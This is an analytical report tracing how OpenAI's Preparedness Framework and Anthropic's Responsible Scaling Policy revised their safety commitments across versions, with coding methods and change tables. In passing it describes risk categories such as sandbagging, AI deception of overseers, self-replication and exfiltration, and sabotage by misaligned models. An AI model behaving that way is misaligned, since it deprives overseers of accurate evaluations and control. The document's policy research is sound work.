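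The disadvantage is that criteria and commitments don't correspond one to one. When xAI weakened its promise of external red-team testing, Stelling and colleagues lowered its scores on three criteria. When DeepMind shortened its description of monitoring after release and also changed "will be updated" to "may be updated" for safety cases, both changes lowered its score on the same criterion. If one change strengthens a commitment and another weakens one under the same criterion, they could cancel out, and a small change may not move the score to the next step. Zhu rejected this kind of scoring as a measure of revision because it would also ignore changes to any commitment outside the 65 criteria.

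The criteria mostly record whether a framework contains a practice, and much less how demanding the practice is. On the frequency of evaluation, version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy scored 100 percent. It called for a full assessment after six months of improvements to a model, or after a fourfold increase in *effective compute*, a measure that combines computing power with gains in efficiency. Naver's three-month schedule scored 90 percent. Anthropic had lengthened its interval from three months to six in version 2.0, but the change can't have lowered its score on this criterion, since the longer interval earned full marks.

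Scoring also still requires some matching, because the scorer has to find every passage in a new version that bears on a criterion. Overlooking one makes the commitment look weaker or absent. Stelling and colleagues read only the frameworks, so a commitment that had moved to a companion document would lose its points.

A checklist is therefore good for judging whether a whole framework has become more or less complete, but tracing is better for finding out what happened to a particular promise.

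### How far coders agree

Both methods depend on judgement, so it matters whether different people, or different models, reach the same result. Stelling and colleagues had one researcher score three of the dimensions and another score governance. Two more reviewed all the scores, and the team iterated until disagreements were minimal. The published scores are therefore a consensus and don't show how often readers working alone would have agreed.

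Zhu measured agreement with *Krippendorff's alpha*, which corrects for the agreement coders would reach by chance:

α = 1 − (observed disagreement ÷ disagreement expected by chance)

A Krippendorff's alpha of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. Suppose two coders sort 100 commitments into "kept" and "removed" and disagree about ten. If they use the two labels equally often, chance would produce disagreement on about half, so alpha is about 0.80. If 90 percent of their labels are "kept", chance would produce disagreement on only about 18 percent, so alpha falls to about 0.45. Krippendorff sets 0.667 as the minimum for even tentative conclusions.

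A Claude model made the first pass over the twelve revisions and produced 710 rows, one for each old commitment and each addition. Each row contains the text from both versions and a reason for the outcome. Zhu reviewed 244 rows individually and accepted the other 466 after checking a sample of 45. Three kinds of check followed.

| Check on the six outcomes | Rows | Alpha |
|---|---|---|
| Three repeat runs by the same model, compared with one another | 710 | 0.90 to 0.91 |
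| Two other Claude models, each compared with the final codes | 50 | 0.92 |
| New runs that coded the disputed rows without seeing earlier codes | 249 | 0.78 |

A row is disputed if at least one repeat run disagreed with the existing code. An alpha of 0.78 on these rows is fairly good, because they exclude all the easy cases. The 0.92 comes from a small sample, with a margin of error from 0.82 to 1.

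Zhu's first review changed four outcome codes. Re-examining the disputed rows, and then comparing them with the blind coding, changed 43, or 6 percent of all rows. Some of these changes corrected missed matches, as with Naver's testing schedule. One likely reason the first review changed so few is that a reviewer who starts from someone else's answer tends to look for mistakes in it, and may not search the new version again for a counterpart the first coder overlooked. It is safer to have a second coder work without seeing the first coder's answers than to have one check them.

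High agreement on outcomes doesn't show that the coders made the same matches. Two coders can both record a commitment as weakened while matching it to different passages in the new version. The repeat runs also started from the existing list of commitments, so they didn't test how consistently coders would draw up that list. Zhu cites Krippendorff's view that this first step, dividing the text into units, shapes a content analysis more than any other decision and is the least visible in its results.

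All the coders in these checks were Claude models, and about a quarter of the old commitments they coded came from the policy of Anthropic, which makes Claude. Models from one family may also share misreadings and so agree on wrong answers. Zhu wrote the codebook, formed the hypothesis and settled the disputed cases, and calls the lack of an independent human coder the study's most consequential limitation. The fifty-row sample and its instructions are public, so another researcher could code it by hand and compare the results.

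## Where did the categories and levels of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework go in version 2?

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023) had four categories of catastrophic risk, each with the same four levels: low, medium, high and critical. OpenAI recorded a model's levels on a Scorecard, and these determined whether it could deploy the model or continue developing it. Version 2, published sixteen months later, replaced most of this system. It also included a short note on what happened to persuasion, model autonomy and the nuclear part of the weapons category. The note serves as a partial table of destinations.

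### The categories

Version 2 divides its categories into Tracked Categories, which have thresholds and required safeguards, and Research Categories, which have no thresholds. The table lists each part of the old categories with its closest counterpart.

| Beta | Version 2 | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity | Cybersecurity (Tracked) | Kept, with new definitions |
| Weapons: biological and chemical | Biological and Chemical (Tracked) | Split |
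| Weapons: nuclear and radiological | Nuclear and Radiological (Research) | Split |
| Model autonomy: AI research | AI Self-improvement (Tracked) | Split |
| Model autonomy: surviving and replicating | Autonomous Replication and Adaptation (Research) | Split |
| Model autonomy: long chains of actions | Long-range Autonomy (Research) | Split |
| Persuasion: changing people's beliefs | None; OpenAI points to other policies | Moved out of the framework |
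| Persuasion: deception | Undermining Safeguards (Research), in part | Split |
| Persuasion: social engineering | Long-range Autonomy (Research), in part | Split, then merged |
| "Unknown unknowns" | Periodic review of the Tracked Categories | Reworded |
| None | Sandbagging (Research) | Added |

OpenAI doesn't mention the moves shown in the rows on deception and social engineering in its note. In the Beta, OpenAI counted tests of both as part of persuasion. Version 2 lists deception under Undermining Safeguards and treats social engineering as a skill that a model might need for Long-range Autonomy. A search of version 2 for "persuasion" finds neither passage, so these moves are easy to miss.

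These matches are only partial. The new passages concern a model that deceives its overseers or tricks people during its own operation. The Beta's sample tests also covered a model that writes a phishing email good enough to make employees hand over their login details.

### What a Research Category obliges OpenAI to do

For a Tracked Category, OpenAI measures the capability in each covered deployment and prepares safeguards for when a model crosses a threshold. For a Research Category, it promises to develop its account of how harm could occur, work on ways of measuring the capability, and share summaries of its findings "where feasible". It also promises to periodically review the latest findings and pass the results to its Safety Advisory Group, which decides whether they justify a change to the framework.

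Each Research Category also has a "potential response". For sandbagging, where a model deliberately underperforms on tests, OpenAI would find a test method that overcomes it or assume a conservative upper bound on the model's real ability. For Long-range Autonomy, OpenAI would require a report on safeguards against misalignment, but only if the model has already reached High or Critical in a Tracked Category.

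The move therefore changed what would happen if a model proved dangerous. In the Beta, a High score for weapons blocked deployment until OpenAI had reduced the risk, whether the weapon was a virus or a radiological device. In version 2, a model that gave serious help with a radiological device would reach no threshold, and OpenAI's potential response is to "heighten safeguards (and consider further actions)" in consultation with the US government. Under the coding rules in the previous section, the commitment's consequence is weaker, even though the words "nuclear" and "radiological" remain.

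OpenAI's reason is that the expertise needed to build a nuclear weapon is classified, so outsiders can't fully study the risk, and that fissile material is hard to get. It tracks a capability only if the risk is plausible, measurable, severe, net new (impossible with existing tools), and either instantaneous or irremediable. Secrecy is a good reason to doubt that the risk is measurable, but a weaker reason for having no fixed consequence if evidence of danger turns up. OpenAI had already noted in the Beta that biological and chemical weapons need less demanding materials, and it still kept them under one rule with nuclear and radiological weapons.

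Version 2 also split up model autonomy. A model could reach the old Critical level by surviving and replicating in the wild, by copying itself out of OpenAI's systems, or by doing AI research fully autonomously. Only the last has a threshold in version 2. OpenAI argues that self-improvement is a distinct risk with its own tests, and that its threat models for the others are not yet mature enough to set thresholds.

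### Persuasion

The Beta defined High persuasion as matching a "country-wide change agent" and Critical as the ability to convince almost anyone to act against their natural interest. One of its two worked examples was about persuasion. A new model scores High, so OpenAI holds it back, tightens security against groups such as foreign disinformation teams, and deploys it only after safeguards have brought the score down to medium. Version 2 has no provision that would trigger those steps for persuasion.

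OpenAI now handles persuasion outside the framework, through the Model Spec (its published rules for how its models should behave), its ban on using its tools for political campaigning or lobbying, and its investigations of misuse. It says it still studies how persuasive its models are, but it names no result that would require it to withhold a model.

OpenAI also links to two different editions of the Model Spec, the February 2025 edition in its note on the categories and the May 2024 edition in the changelog. According to CNA's *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines* (October 2026), OpenAI has since reorganised the document around five values, including human agency. An analyst checking what became of the persuasion category has to decide which edition to read.

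OpenAI said it made the change because persuasion doesn't fit its definition of severe harm, which is "the death or grave injury of thousands of people" or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. It also said that many of the problems need society-wide solutions, such as laws on labelling AI-generated content.

In *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz calls this argument "entirely unpersuasive". He accepts that society has a part to play, but doubts that any society-level response could cope with a model at the old Critical level. He thinks a company should track such a risk long before it becomes a problem.

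The Beta partly supports his side. OpenAI described its first categories as a minimal set of "tripwires" for catastrophe, and listed controlling nation-states and extracting secrets among the uses of a superhuman persuader. A capability can serve as a tripwire without itself causing thousands of deaths. In version 2, a Research Category can also cover an ability that poses no direct risk but could undermine other safeguards. A model that could talk OpenAI's staff into ignoring a rule would seem to qualify, so the definition of severe harm is a better explanation for dropping persuasion from the tracked categories than for leaving it out of the Research Categories.

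Goldman and Kahn (2025) wrote in the headline of their Fortune report, *OpenAI updated its safety framework*, that OpenAI "no longer sees mass manipulation and disinformation as a critical risk". That is a fair summary in everyday English, but "Critical" is also the name of a level in the framework, and OpenAI had not placed any model at that level in 2025. The company removed the whole scale for persuasion, including the High level, which would have applied before Critical.

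### From four levels to two

OpenAI dropped the "low" and "medium" levels because, according to the changelog, they "were not operationally involved" in its work. Removing them did not in itself change the Beta's limits on deployment and development. The Beta required a score of medium or below for deployment, which is the same as below High, and a score of high or below for development, which is the same as below Critical.

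The lower levels were also meant to give early warning. OpenAI wrote in the Beta that tracking gradations would help it "get in front of escalating threats". For example, Medium for cybersecurity meant that a model more than doubled the speed of skilled attackers at key tasks. Readers who saw a model go from Low to Medium would have known that it was getting closer to High. OpenAI still promises to publish its capability evaluations for major deployments, but there is no longer a public scale below High to compare them with. The most accurate table would give this change two rows, one marking the deployment rule as retained and the other marking the disclosure as weakened.

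Keeping the names of the upper levels didn't keep their meaning. The table compares four thresholds.

| Threshold | Beta | Version 2 | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity, Critical | Working exploits for unknown flaws "across all software projects" | The same "in many hardened real-world critical systems" | Easier to reach |
| Weapons, High | Helps an expert develop a novel threat, or someone with basic training create one | Only helps someone with basic training create a known threat | Mostly harder |
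| Weapons, Critical | Includes enabling "anyone" to create a known threat | Leaves this out | Harder |
| AI research, Critical | Does AI research fully autonomously | Does it at a superhuman level, or speeds up progress fivefold for several months | Harder |

The weapons row is marked "mostly" because OpenAI now measures how much a model helps compared with the tools available in 2021. This baseline is fixed, so better tools released since then don't make the threshold harder to reach.

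The cybersecurity change already mattered in September 2026, when OpenAI placed Astra at Critical. OpenAI said the model could find and exploit unknown flaws "across many well-protected systems", which fits version 2's wording but would not have met version 1's requirement of exploits across all software. Astra might still have qualified under the other half of the definition, on devising novel attacks from a high-level goal, which is nearly identical in both versions.

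### From scores to safeguards

OpenAI renamed, split or dropped the other rules. The last column gives the item in OpenAI's changelog that covers each change, if there is one.

| Beta | Version 2 | Changelog |
|---|---|---|
| Scorecard with levels before and after safeguards | Capabilities Report and Safeguards Report | Item 8 |
| "Only models with a post-mitigation score of 'medium' or below can be deployed" | Models at High "must have safeguards that sufficiently minimize the associated risk" | Item 9 |
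| Only models scoring "high" or below "can be developed further" | At Critical, "halt further development" until OpenAI has specified adequate safeguards | Item 7, in general terms |
| Tighter security at High, which "might require" certain measures | Six groups of practices that OpenAI "will require" | Item 7, in general terms |
| Tests during training, including when effective compute more than doubles | Tests before each covered deployment, and earlier if forecasts justify it | None |
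| Independent auditors check the Scorecard evaluations | The advisory group "may opt to get independent expert opinion" | None |
| The Preparedness team reports monthly | Reports on each covered deployment; no named team | None |
| Safety drills, recommended at least yearly | None | Item 10 |

The deployment rule changed the most. Under the Beta, OpenAI tested a model before and after adding safeguards and compared the score after safeguards with the limit. The changelog reasonably calls this a "flawed approach". A model that OpenAI has trained to refuse dangerous requests will score low on a test of dangerous ability, but a user who gets past the refusals can still use the model's full ability. Under version 2, OpenAI instead assesses each safeguard separately, using a measure of effectiveness specific to that safeguard.

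Version 2's standard is less definite. Outsiders could compare a score of medium in the Beta with a published definition, whereas the Safety Advisory Group now decides what "sufficiently minimize" means in each case. Zach Stein-Perlman, who writes ailabwatch, called the new version "clearly better but underspecified". He welcomed its attention to misaligned models inside the company, which the Beta had covered in a single sentence, but found the planned safeguards against them inadequate. In OpenAI's table of thresholds, only High cybersecurity requires such safeguards, and only for large-scale internal use. For High self-improvement, the table lists only security controls.

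In a February 7, 2025 update on its voluntary commitments for the Paris AI summit, OpenAI (2025) repeated that only models with a post-mitigation score of "high" or below could continue in development. Version 2 replaced this rule 67 days later.

Matching by vocabulary could give the wrong result for two rows. Both versions mention third-party auditors, but the Beta's were to check whether OpenAI had reported its test results accurately, while version 2's check the company's security controls. OpenAI uses the word "deprioritize" for the change to safety drills, but version 2 has no provision on drills, so the commitment has been removed.

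Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI preparedness team*, relays a Financial Times report that OpenAI disbanded its Preparedness team in July 2026, which the company disputes. The Beta assigned several duties to that team, so disbanding it would have left no one designated to carry them out. Version 2 doesn't assign those duties to a particular team, so the dispute doesn't affect whether OpenAI is following its text.

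### Two contested rows

In the Beta, OpenAI promised to "continue to enable external research and government access for model releases". In version 2, it will work with third parties to evaluate a model if it decides that the deployment warrants deeper testing, and only "when available and feasible". Zhu first coded the old commitment as removed. All three repeat codings matched it to the new clause, and Zhu changed the outcome to weakened.

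The new clause is a weaker version of the old commitment if that commitment was about outside testing. If it was about access, very little of it remains, because the clause covers evaluations that OpenAI arranges and doesn't mention government access or independent research. The Beta's stated purpose for access was deeper testing of models, which favors classifying the commitment as weakened rather than removed. Zhu's count of weakened, removed and relocated commitments is 30 under either classification. OpenAI doesn't mention the change in its changelog or announcement.

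The other contested row is footnote 6 of version 2, which covers models that OpenAI distils (trains a smaller model on a larger one's outputs), fine-tunes or quantizes (stores with less numerical precision). If the original model was below High, the new one "will ordinarily not require additional safety measures" unless there is reason to believe its capability has increased significantly.

The footnote is new text, but it creates an exception to an existing rule. In the Beta, OpenAI promised to run its evaluations as often as necessary to catch any non-trivial change in capability. Zhu therefore coded the footnote as a weakening that the changelog doesn't mention. Searching for "fine-tuned" would lead to the wrong predecessor, OpenAI's promise to test the worst case by fine-tuning models for misuse.

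Despite the exception, version 2 still covers significant changes in how OpenAI deploys a model, such as letting customers fine-tune it, and smaller models with unexpected jumps in capability. The exception is easier to defend for quantizing, which makes a model cheaper to run without training it further, than for fine-tuning. OpenAI warned in the Beta that fine-tuning may bring out more of a model's ability in a particular risk category. The exception applies until someone suspects an increase in capability, but it may waive the tests that would reveal one.

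### The changelog beside Zhu's count

OpenAI's changelog has twelve items, while Zhu counted 42 material changes. The table shows how many of these changes a reader could identify from the changelog and announcement, including the direction of each change.

| Kind of change | Number | Identified with direction |
|---|---|---|
| Weakened, removed or relocated | 30 | 11 |
| Strengthened | 2 | 1 |
| Added | 10 | 6 |
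| Total | 42 | 18 |

Of the other 24 changes, OpenAI mentioned 14 only in general terms and left out ten. That is still the best overall result among the six developers that published any account of their revisions.

The items' wording helps explain the difference. Four of the twelve begin with "Clarify", including the one on *marginal risk*, the extra risk a release adds to what other developers' models already pose. Under that item, OpenAI may lower its required safeguards if another developer releases a High or Critical model without comparable protection. OpenAI must first confirm that this has happened, judge that lowering its safeguards doesn't meaningfully increase the overall risk, announce the adjustment, and keep its own safeguards stronger than the other developer's. Zhu coded this as an announced weakening because the item describes the new policy, though in mild terms.

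The changelog item headed "Clarify the governance process" is less informative. In the Beta, company leaders chose the Safety Advisory Group's members in consultation with the board, and the board would receive documents without having to ask for them. Version 2 omits both provisions, and the item doesn't mention either.

OpenAI's items and Zhu's changes don't correspond one to one. The item introducing Research Categories, for example, affects several old commitments, and a single commitment can fall under two items.

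### The Frontier Governance Framework and the promised rewrite

In May 2026, OpenAI published a companion to the Preparedness Framework, the *Frontier Governance Framework*. It serves as OpenAI's official framework under California's law and as the public summary of the framework that the EU's code of practice requires. OpenAI states that the two documents overlap and together describe its practices, and that the Preparedness Framework "remains the foundation" for managing the most serious risks. Zhu didn't use the newer document to trace the Beta's commitments because it appeared thirteen months after version 2.

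Some of the Beta's features reappear in it, at least in name:

- **Weapons:** the category again covers chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats. But the two upper tiers mention only biological and chemical ones, and the text repeats version 2's explanation of why nuclear risk is hard to study.
- **Persuasion:** "harmful manipulation" is a category, but it has no tiers. OpenAI calls its approach exploratory and prefers monitoring after release to testing beforehand.
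- **Lower levels:** cybersecurity has three tiers. The top two closely follow High and Critical, and the first covers models below High.
- **Autonomy:** a "loss of control" category has three tiers that cover autonomy and deception, though OpenAI describes them as exploratory except where they concern self-improvement.

OpenAI has restored the Beta's nuclear and persuasion headings, but without thresholds that would stop a release. An analyst who matched these categories to the Beta by label would wrongly conclude that the rules had been restored too. The newer document also defines harm more broadly. It covers incidents with more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage, while the threshold in version 2 is thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

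The division into two documents may also affect future revisions. California requires developers to publish a justification for material changes to the framework they adopt under its law, and OpenAI has chosen the Frontier Governance Framework for that purpose. OpenAI could therefore probably rewrite the Preparedness Framework without having to publish a justification, unless the rewrite also changed the Frontier Governance Framework.

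As of early December, OpenAI does not appear to have published the rewrite that Constantin reported in August 2026. In version 2, OpenAI said it expected to update the framework before any model reached Critical. Astra reached that level before any such update appeared, and OpenAI's September 1 announcement still linked to the April 2025 version. Two months later, OpenAI was still using the same levels when it rated a new security model Critical, up from High for its predecessor, and released it to vetted customers (CNA, *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating*).

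OpenAI has since described practices that have no full counterpart in version 2. Its November post *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes safety reviews before a model can advance from research to internal use and from there to public release, along with new requirements for safety cases and for evidence of aligned behavior throughout training. If OpenAI includes these in its next framework, a comparison with version 2 alone will show them as additions, although the company had already described them as its practice.

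## Where did the commitments in Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy go in versions 2.0 and 3.0?

Anthropic has rewritten its Responsible Scaling Policy twice, for version 2.0 in October 2024 and for version 3.0 in February 2026. Zhu traced the old commitments through both rewrites.

| | 1.0 to 2.0 | 2.2 to 3.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Old commitments traced | 73 | 69 |
| Weakened, removed or relocated | 47 | 56 |
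| Strengthened | 10 | 4 |
| No material change | 16 | 9 |
| Added | 22 | 26 |

The table leaves out anything Anthropic dropped in versions 2.1 and 2.2, because those versions came between the two comparisons. The omissions include at least one commitment, on AI Safety Levels.

### The changed meaning of "AI Safety Level"

In version 1.0, "AI Safety Level" (ASL) meant both a class of model and the measures Anthropic had to take for that class, so "ASL-3" could refer to a model with certain dangerous abilities or to the protections around it. Version 2.0 separated the two into *Capability Thresholds* and *Required Safeguards*. Anthropic kept the term ASL but explained in the changelog that it now referred to groups of safeguards.

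The separation let Anthropic attach different safeguards to different abilities. In version 2.2, a model needed both the deployment and security halves of the ASL-3 Standard if it could significantly help people with basic technical training make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear (CBRN) weapons. A model that could do all the work of an entry-level researcher at Anthropic needed only the security half and a written case that the company had dealt with the risk of the model pursuing misaligned goals.

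The ASL label is therefore a poor guide to where a provision went. An old sentence about "ASL-3 models" corresponds to a newer one about models that have crossed a particular threshold, which may not mention ASLs. A text-reuse program would tend to pair the old sentence with a passage on the ASL-3 Standard, because the two share a distinctive term. Analysts can avoid this by first deciding whether each old sentence is about models or measures, then looking for its counterpart among the thresholds if it is about models and among the safeguards if it is about measures.

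The new meaning also made one old promise obsolete. Anthropic had committed to define the tests for the next level by the time it developed models at a given level. It dropped this commitment in version 2.1, explaining that thresholds "do not naturally come grouped in discrete levels", and promised instead to reconsider its whole list of thresholds whenever it upgraded its safeguards.

Anthropic narrowed the term again in version 3.0, where an appendix uses it only for the protections the company maintains for existing models. For future abilities, version 3.0 describes the argument a developer should be able to make about risk, without listing controls. The "ASL-4 Security Standard", which version 2.2 required at its highest threshold for AI research, therefore has no successor under that name. The closest passage is only a recommendation to the industry, for security "roughly in line with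 RAND SL4". Despite the similar label, SL4 belongs to a separate scale created by the research organisation RAND.

### Other changes in version 2.0

Version 1.0 had a threshold for autonomous replication and adaptation, roughly a model's ability to keep itself running and copy itself. In version 2.0, Anthropic turned this threshold into a "checkpoint". Reaching it led to more tests and faster preparation, instead of automatically triggering stronger safeguards as the threshold would have. Anthropic explained that it no longer thought these abilities called for the ASL-3 Standard at the levels it had first considered. Version 2.2 defined the checkpoint as a wide range of software tasks that would take an expert two to eight hours, and version 3.0 has no equivalent.

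Anthropic lengthened the interval between comprehensive assessments from three months to six because, according to its changelog, the shorter interval had forced teams to prioritize frequent testing over better testing. Anthropic also reported on its policy page that its most recent round had missed the old deadline by three days. This was one of four places where the company found it had fallen short of version 1.0.

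| Shortfall under version 1.0 | What Anthropic did |
|---|---|
| Finished evaluations three days after the three-month interval | Extended the interval to six months and clarified its definition |
| Replaced the placeholder tasks in its autonomy tests without updating the policy | Resolved the ambiguity about whether this required an update |
| Left some basic prompting techniques out of its tests | Began tracking such gaps |
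| Did not design one set of tests to show the required sixfold buffer | Replaced the buffer with informal forecasts |

In three of the four cases, Anthropic changed the text of the rule it had not followed or might not have followed. It judged that all four cases posed minimal risk, and trying to follow a rule may well show a developer that it is badly designed. But a correspondence table would show the longer interval only as a weakening, and readers would have to check the policy page to learn that Anthropic had just overrun the shorter one.

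One changelog heading is misleading. Under "Clarified ASL-3 and ASL-2 security threat models", Anthropic discloses that it removed a commitment to protect ASL-2 models against distillation attacks, in which someone trains a copy on a model's outputs. An analyst who read only the headings would record a clarification. Labels matter less if the analyst matches provisions by subject. Zhu, for example, has a single category for "security and containment", so a measure relabelled from one to the other can still be matched.

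The changelog was fairly informative overall. Its eleven items identified 35 of the 79 material changes and their direction, mentioned another 32 in general terms, and left out 12. Anthropic described a larger share of the weakenings than of the strengthenings, the reverse of the pattern in the other seven revisions published with an account of their changes. However, there were only ten strengthenings, too few to support a firm conclusion.

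### From "pause" to "act promptly"

One of the 12 missing changes concerned the policy's best-known promise. In version 1.0, Anthropic committed to "pause the scaling" of its models, delay their deployment, or both, whenever its ability to build them exceeded its ability to follow the safety procedures for their level. Zhu matched this to a passage in version 2.0 that says Anthropic will "act promptly to reduce interim risk to acceptable levels" if a model needs ASL-3 safeguards it can't yet provide. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who oversees the policy, may approve interim measures that are faster or simpler but give the same level of assurance.

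Zhu coded the change as an unannounced weakening. The outcome seems right, but the passage is only part of the counterpart. The same section of version 2.2 contains two more provisions, and Anthropic's changelog records no change to them since version 2.0:

- If interim measures aren't enough, Anthropic will withdraw the model from use or, where the problem is security, delete its weights (the numbers that make up a trained model).
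- If a new model in training is at least as capable as one that needs the ASL-3 Security Standard, Anthropic will pause training until that standard is in place.

The old promise therefore split into three, and a narrower promise to pause remains. Under a footnote, Anthropic may continue training once the security standard is in place, even if the deployment standard isn't. But the new text also mentions deleting weights, a severe consequence that the old sentence didn't include. A coder who considered all three passages would keep Zhu's code but flag the change as mixed.

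In the changelog, Anthropic describes version 2.0 as more flexible while "maintaining our commitment not to train or deploy models" without adequate safeguards. Version 2.0 opens with the same general statement, but the section that set out what the company would do became more permissive.

### The sections of version 2.2 and their counterparts

In version 3.0, Anthropic rearranged the whole document and published no redline. The table shows where the main parts went.

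| Version 2.2 | Closest part of version 3.0 |
|---|---|
| Capability Thresholds (section 2, Appendix C) | First column of the table of industry recommendations |
| Required Safeguards (sections 2 and 4) | Company and industry columns of the same table; Frontier Safety Roadmap |
| Capability and safeguards assessments (sections 3 to 5) | Risk Reports |
| When to restrict deployment and training (section 6) | Appendix A, on competitors; risk-benefit discussion in Risk Reports |
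| Governance and transparency (section 7) | Governance; publication and external review of Risk Reports |
| ASL-2 Standard (Appendix B) | No list of controls; Appendix B explains how Anthropic now uses the term ASL |

The Roadmap and the Risk Reports, which Anthropic calls new requirements, both have predecessors. In version 2.2, Anthropic promised to publish plans for future safeguards, and in October 2024 it had posted what it called "non-binding descriptions" of its ASL-3 plans. The Roadmap adds goals that the company will openly grade itself on. Risk Reports continue the Capability Reports and Safeguards Reports of version 2.2, and in its announcement Anthropic describes its Safeguards Report of May 2025 as a "proto-Risk Report". An analyst who took "new" at face value would overcount additions and might record the old reports as removed.

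The thresholds changed more than their place in the document suggests.

| Threshold in version 2.2 | Closest threshold in version 3.0 | Main difference |
|---|---|---|
| CBRN-3: helps people with basic technical training | Non-novel chemical or biological weapons | No longer covers nuclear or radiological weapons |
| CBRN-4: substantially helps moderately resourced state programmes | Novel chemical or biological weapons | Also drops nuclear and radiological weapons; covers more kinds of actor |
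| AI R&D-4: automates an entry-level researcher | High-stakes sabotage opportunities, in part | Depends on the model's access and autonomy, not on whose job it can do |
| AI R&D-5: dramatically accelerates AI progress | Automated R&D in key domains | Covers fields such as energy and weapons as well as AI |
| Two-to-eight-hour checkpoint | None | Removed |

The third row is the least certain. The two definitions describe quite different abilities, but they are paired because they lead to similar requirements. At AI R&D-4, Anthropic had to make a case that it had dealt with the risk from misaligned models, and at the sabotage threshold it has to discuss much the same risk in its Risk Reports. Anthropic had already promised sabotage risk reports for future models clearly more capable than Claude Opus 4.5, and it published one for Claude Opus 4.6 two weeks before version 3.0.

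Neither the new table nor the announcement mentions that nuclear and radiological weapons were dropped. OpenAI made a similar change in 2025 but explained it.

The acceleration threshold is still roughly a doubling of the rate of progress, but the figures used to illustrate it aren't directly comparable across versions. In version 2.2, Anthropic estimated that effective computing power had grown about 35-fold in a normal year, from a 4.2-fold increase in computing power, a 2.8-fold gain in algorithms and a 3-fold gain from improvements after training. Fitting two such years into one would mean growth of about 35 × 35, which Anthropic rounded to 1,000-fold. Version 3.0 gave no figure, and a footnote added in version 3.1 used an example of 81-fold. That figure is lower because the newer example starts from a ninefold baseline and leaves out improvements after training.

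### What happened to the governance provisions

The governance section changed least. The paragraph that bars Anthropic from using non-disparagement agreements to silence safety concerns is identical. The yearly outside review of compliance moved here from the transparency section. In version 2.2, the Responsible Scaling Officer had to tell the board promptly about noncompliance that posed a material risk. Version 3.0 keeps this duty but moves it to the rule on noncompliance reports.

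Two promises from the old section have no counterpart in version 3.0. Anthropic no longer promises to notify the US government when a model needs more than ASL-2 protection, though its models had already passed that point in May 2025. It also no longer promises to develop and rehearse procedures for emergencies, including a pause in training.

Anthropic expanded staff access to its risk assessments and then partly reversed this. Under version 2.2, most staff saw summaries of these assessments and a smaller group saw minimally redacted copies. Version 3.0 gave all regular-clearance staff the unredacted Risk Reports. Version 3.4 limited the unredacted reports to a group of at least 200 employees and gave other regular-clearance staff minimally redacted ones. Staff access under version 3.4 is weaker than under version 3.3 but stronger than under version 2.2.

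In version 2.2, Anthropic's rule for changing the policy included a promise to "record any differences from the prior draft in a change log". The two-sentence entry for version 3.0 doesn't do this, and the post it links to omits 27 of the 86 material changes. Anthropic kept the rule in version 3.0, but it may now publish a new version on the day it takes effect. Previously, it promised to publish new versions before they took effect.

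### Five commitments from version 2.2

The table follows five commitments that Zhu quotes in full.

| Commitment | Version 2.2 | Version 3.0 or companion document | Zhu's final code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pausing training | "we will pause training until we have implemented the ASL-3 Security Standard" | "We will delay AI development and deployment as needed", if Anthropic is in the lead | Weakened |
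| Deleting weights | "we will delete model weights" | None | Removed |
| Capabilities under watch | "maintain a list of capabilities that we think require significant investigation" | None | Removed |
| Evaluation trigger | "4x or more in Effective Compute", or six months of improvements | A Risk Report "every 3-6 months" | Weakened (at first removed) |
| Security audits | "a sampling-based audit of the operating effectiveness of the defined controls" | Controls are "regularly tested and independently reviewed" | Relocated (at first removed) |

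#### Pausing training

The new promise to delay applies only to *highly capable* models, which version 3.0 defines as those that could automate or dramatically accelerate the work of large, top-tier research teams. Even for these models, whether Anthropic has to delay depends on its competitors.

| Situation | Does Anthropic promise to delay? |
|---|---|
| Clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model | Yes, until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or loses its lead |
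| Strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can show strong safety | Yes, until its own protections are as good |
| A competitor has such a model, or soon will, without strong safety | No |

The last row describes the situation that led Anthropic to rewrite the policy. If Anthropic justifies going ahead mainly by pointing to the risks that other developers already pose, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must explicitly approve the Risk Report, which must describe the competition and Anthropic's efforts to bring about regulation. In that case, insufficient safeguards now require approval and a published explanation instead of a pause.

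Version 2.2 already contained an early form of this rule. A footnote to the provision on policy changes let Anthropic consider lowering its Required Safeguards if another developer passed a threshold, or was about to, without equivalent protections. Anthropic would then have to acknowledge the overall risk and invest significantly in making the case for regulation to the US government. The duty to acknowledge risk is now among the general expectations for Risk Reports, and the duty to make the case for regulation has become a duty to report what Anthropic did. The new governance section contains no counterpart to the footnote.

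Anthropic dropped the pause commitment, but in the company column it still promises to maintain or improve its existing ASL-3 measures against chemical and biological weapons.

Version 3.1 clarified that Anthropic remains free to pause when the policy doesn't require it, and version 3.4 added that Anthropic "would strongly consider" doing so. On the scale Zhu uses, "consider" is two steps below "will". According to Eadicicco (2026), in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, chief executive Dario Amodei has since announced, on November 30, that the company had paused the general release of new advanced models so that its safety and security measures could keep up. The pause could be voluntary or could fulfil one of the promises on competitors. To tell which, an analyst would have to know how Anthropic assessed its lead.

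#### Deleting weights

Under version 2.2, Anthropic would delete a model's weights only if it could neither meet the ASL-3 Security Standard nor find adequate interim measures, a situation it considered unlikely. Zhu first coded the removal of this commitment as partly announced, because the announcement doesn't mention weights. Zhu later coded it as announced, because the announcement describes a general move away from unilateral commitments that were hard to meet.

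The later code is generous, because Anthropic's explanation concerns safeguards at levels it hadn't yet reached, whereas this promise concerned ASL-3 safeguards, which it had already put in place at what it called reasonable cost. The better argument for dropping the promise is that it served little purpose once those safeguards were running, but Anthropic didn't make that argument in the announcement.

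#### Capabilities under watch

The list had one entry, for cyberattacks. Anthropic promised to consult experts, test its models before or after deployment, and document any important results alongside its Capability Reports. Version 3.0 contains neither the list nor the entry, and it has no threshold for cyberattacks.

The new rule that each Risk Report must set out the criteria for deciding which catastrophic risks to assess doesn't replace the old commitment, though a coder might match the two. It doesn't require a list of abilities that might soon need a threshold, or any work on cyberattacks. Zhu's re-examination confirmed that the commitment was removed, which the announcement doesn't mention.

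#### The evaluation trigger

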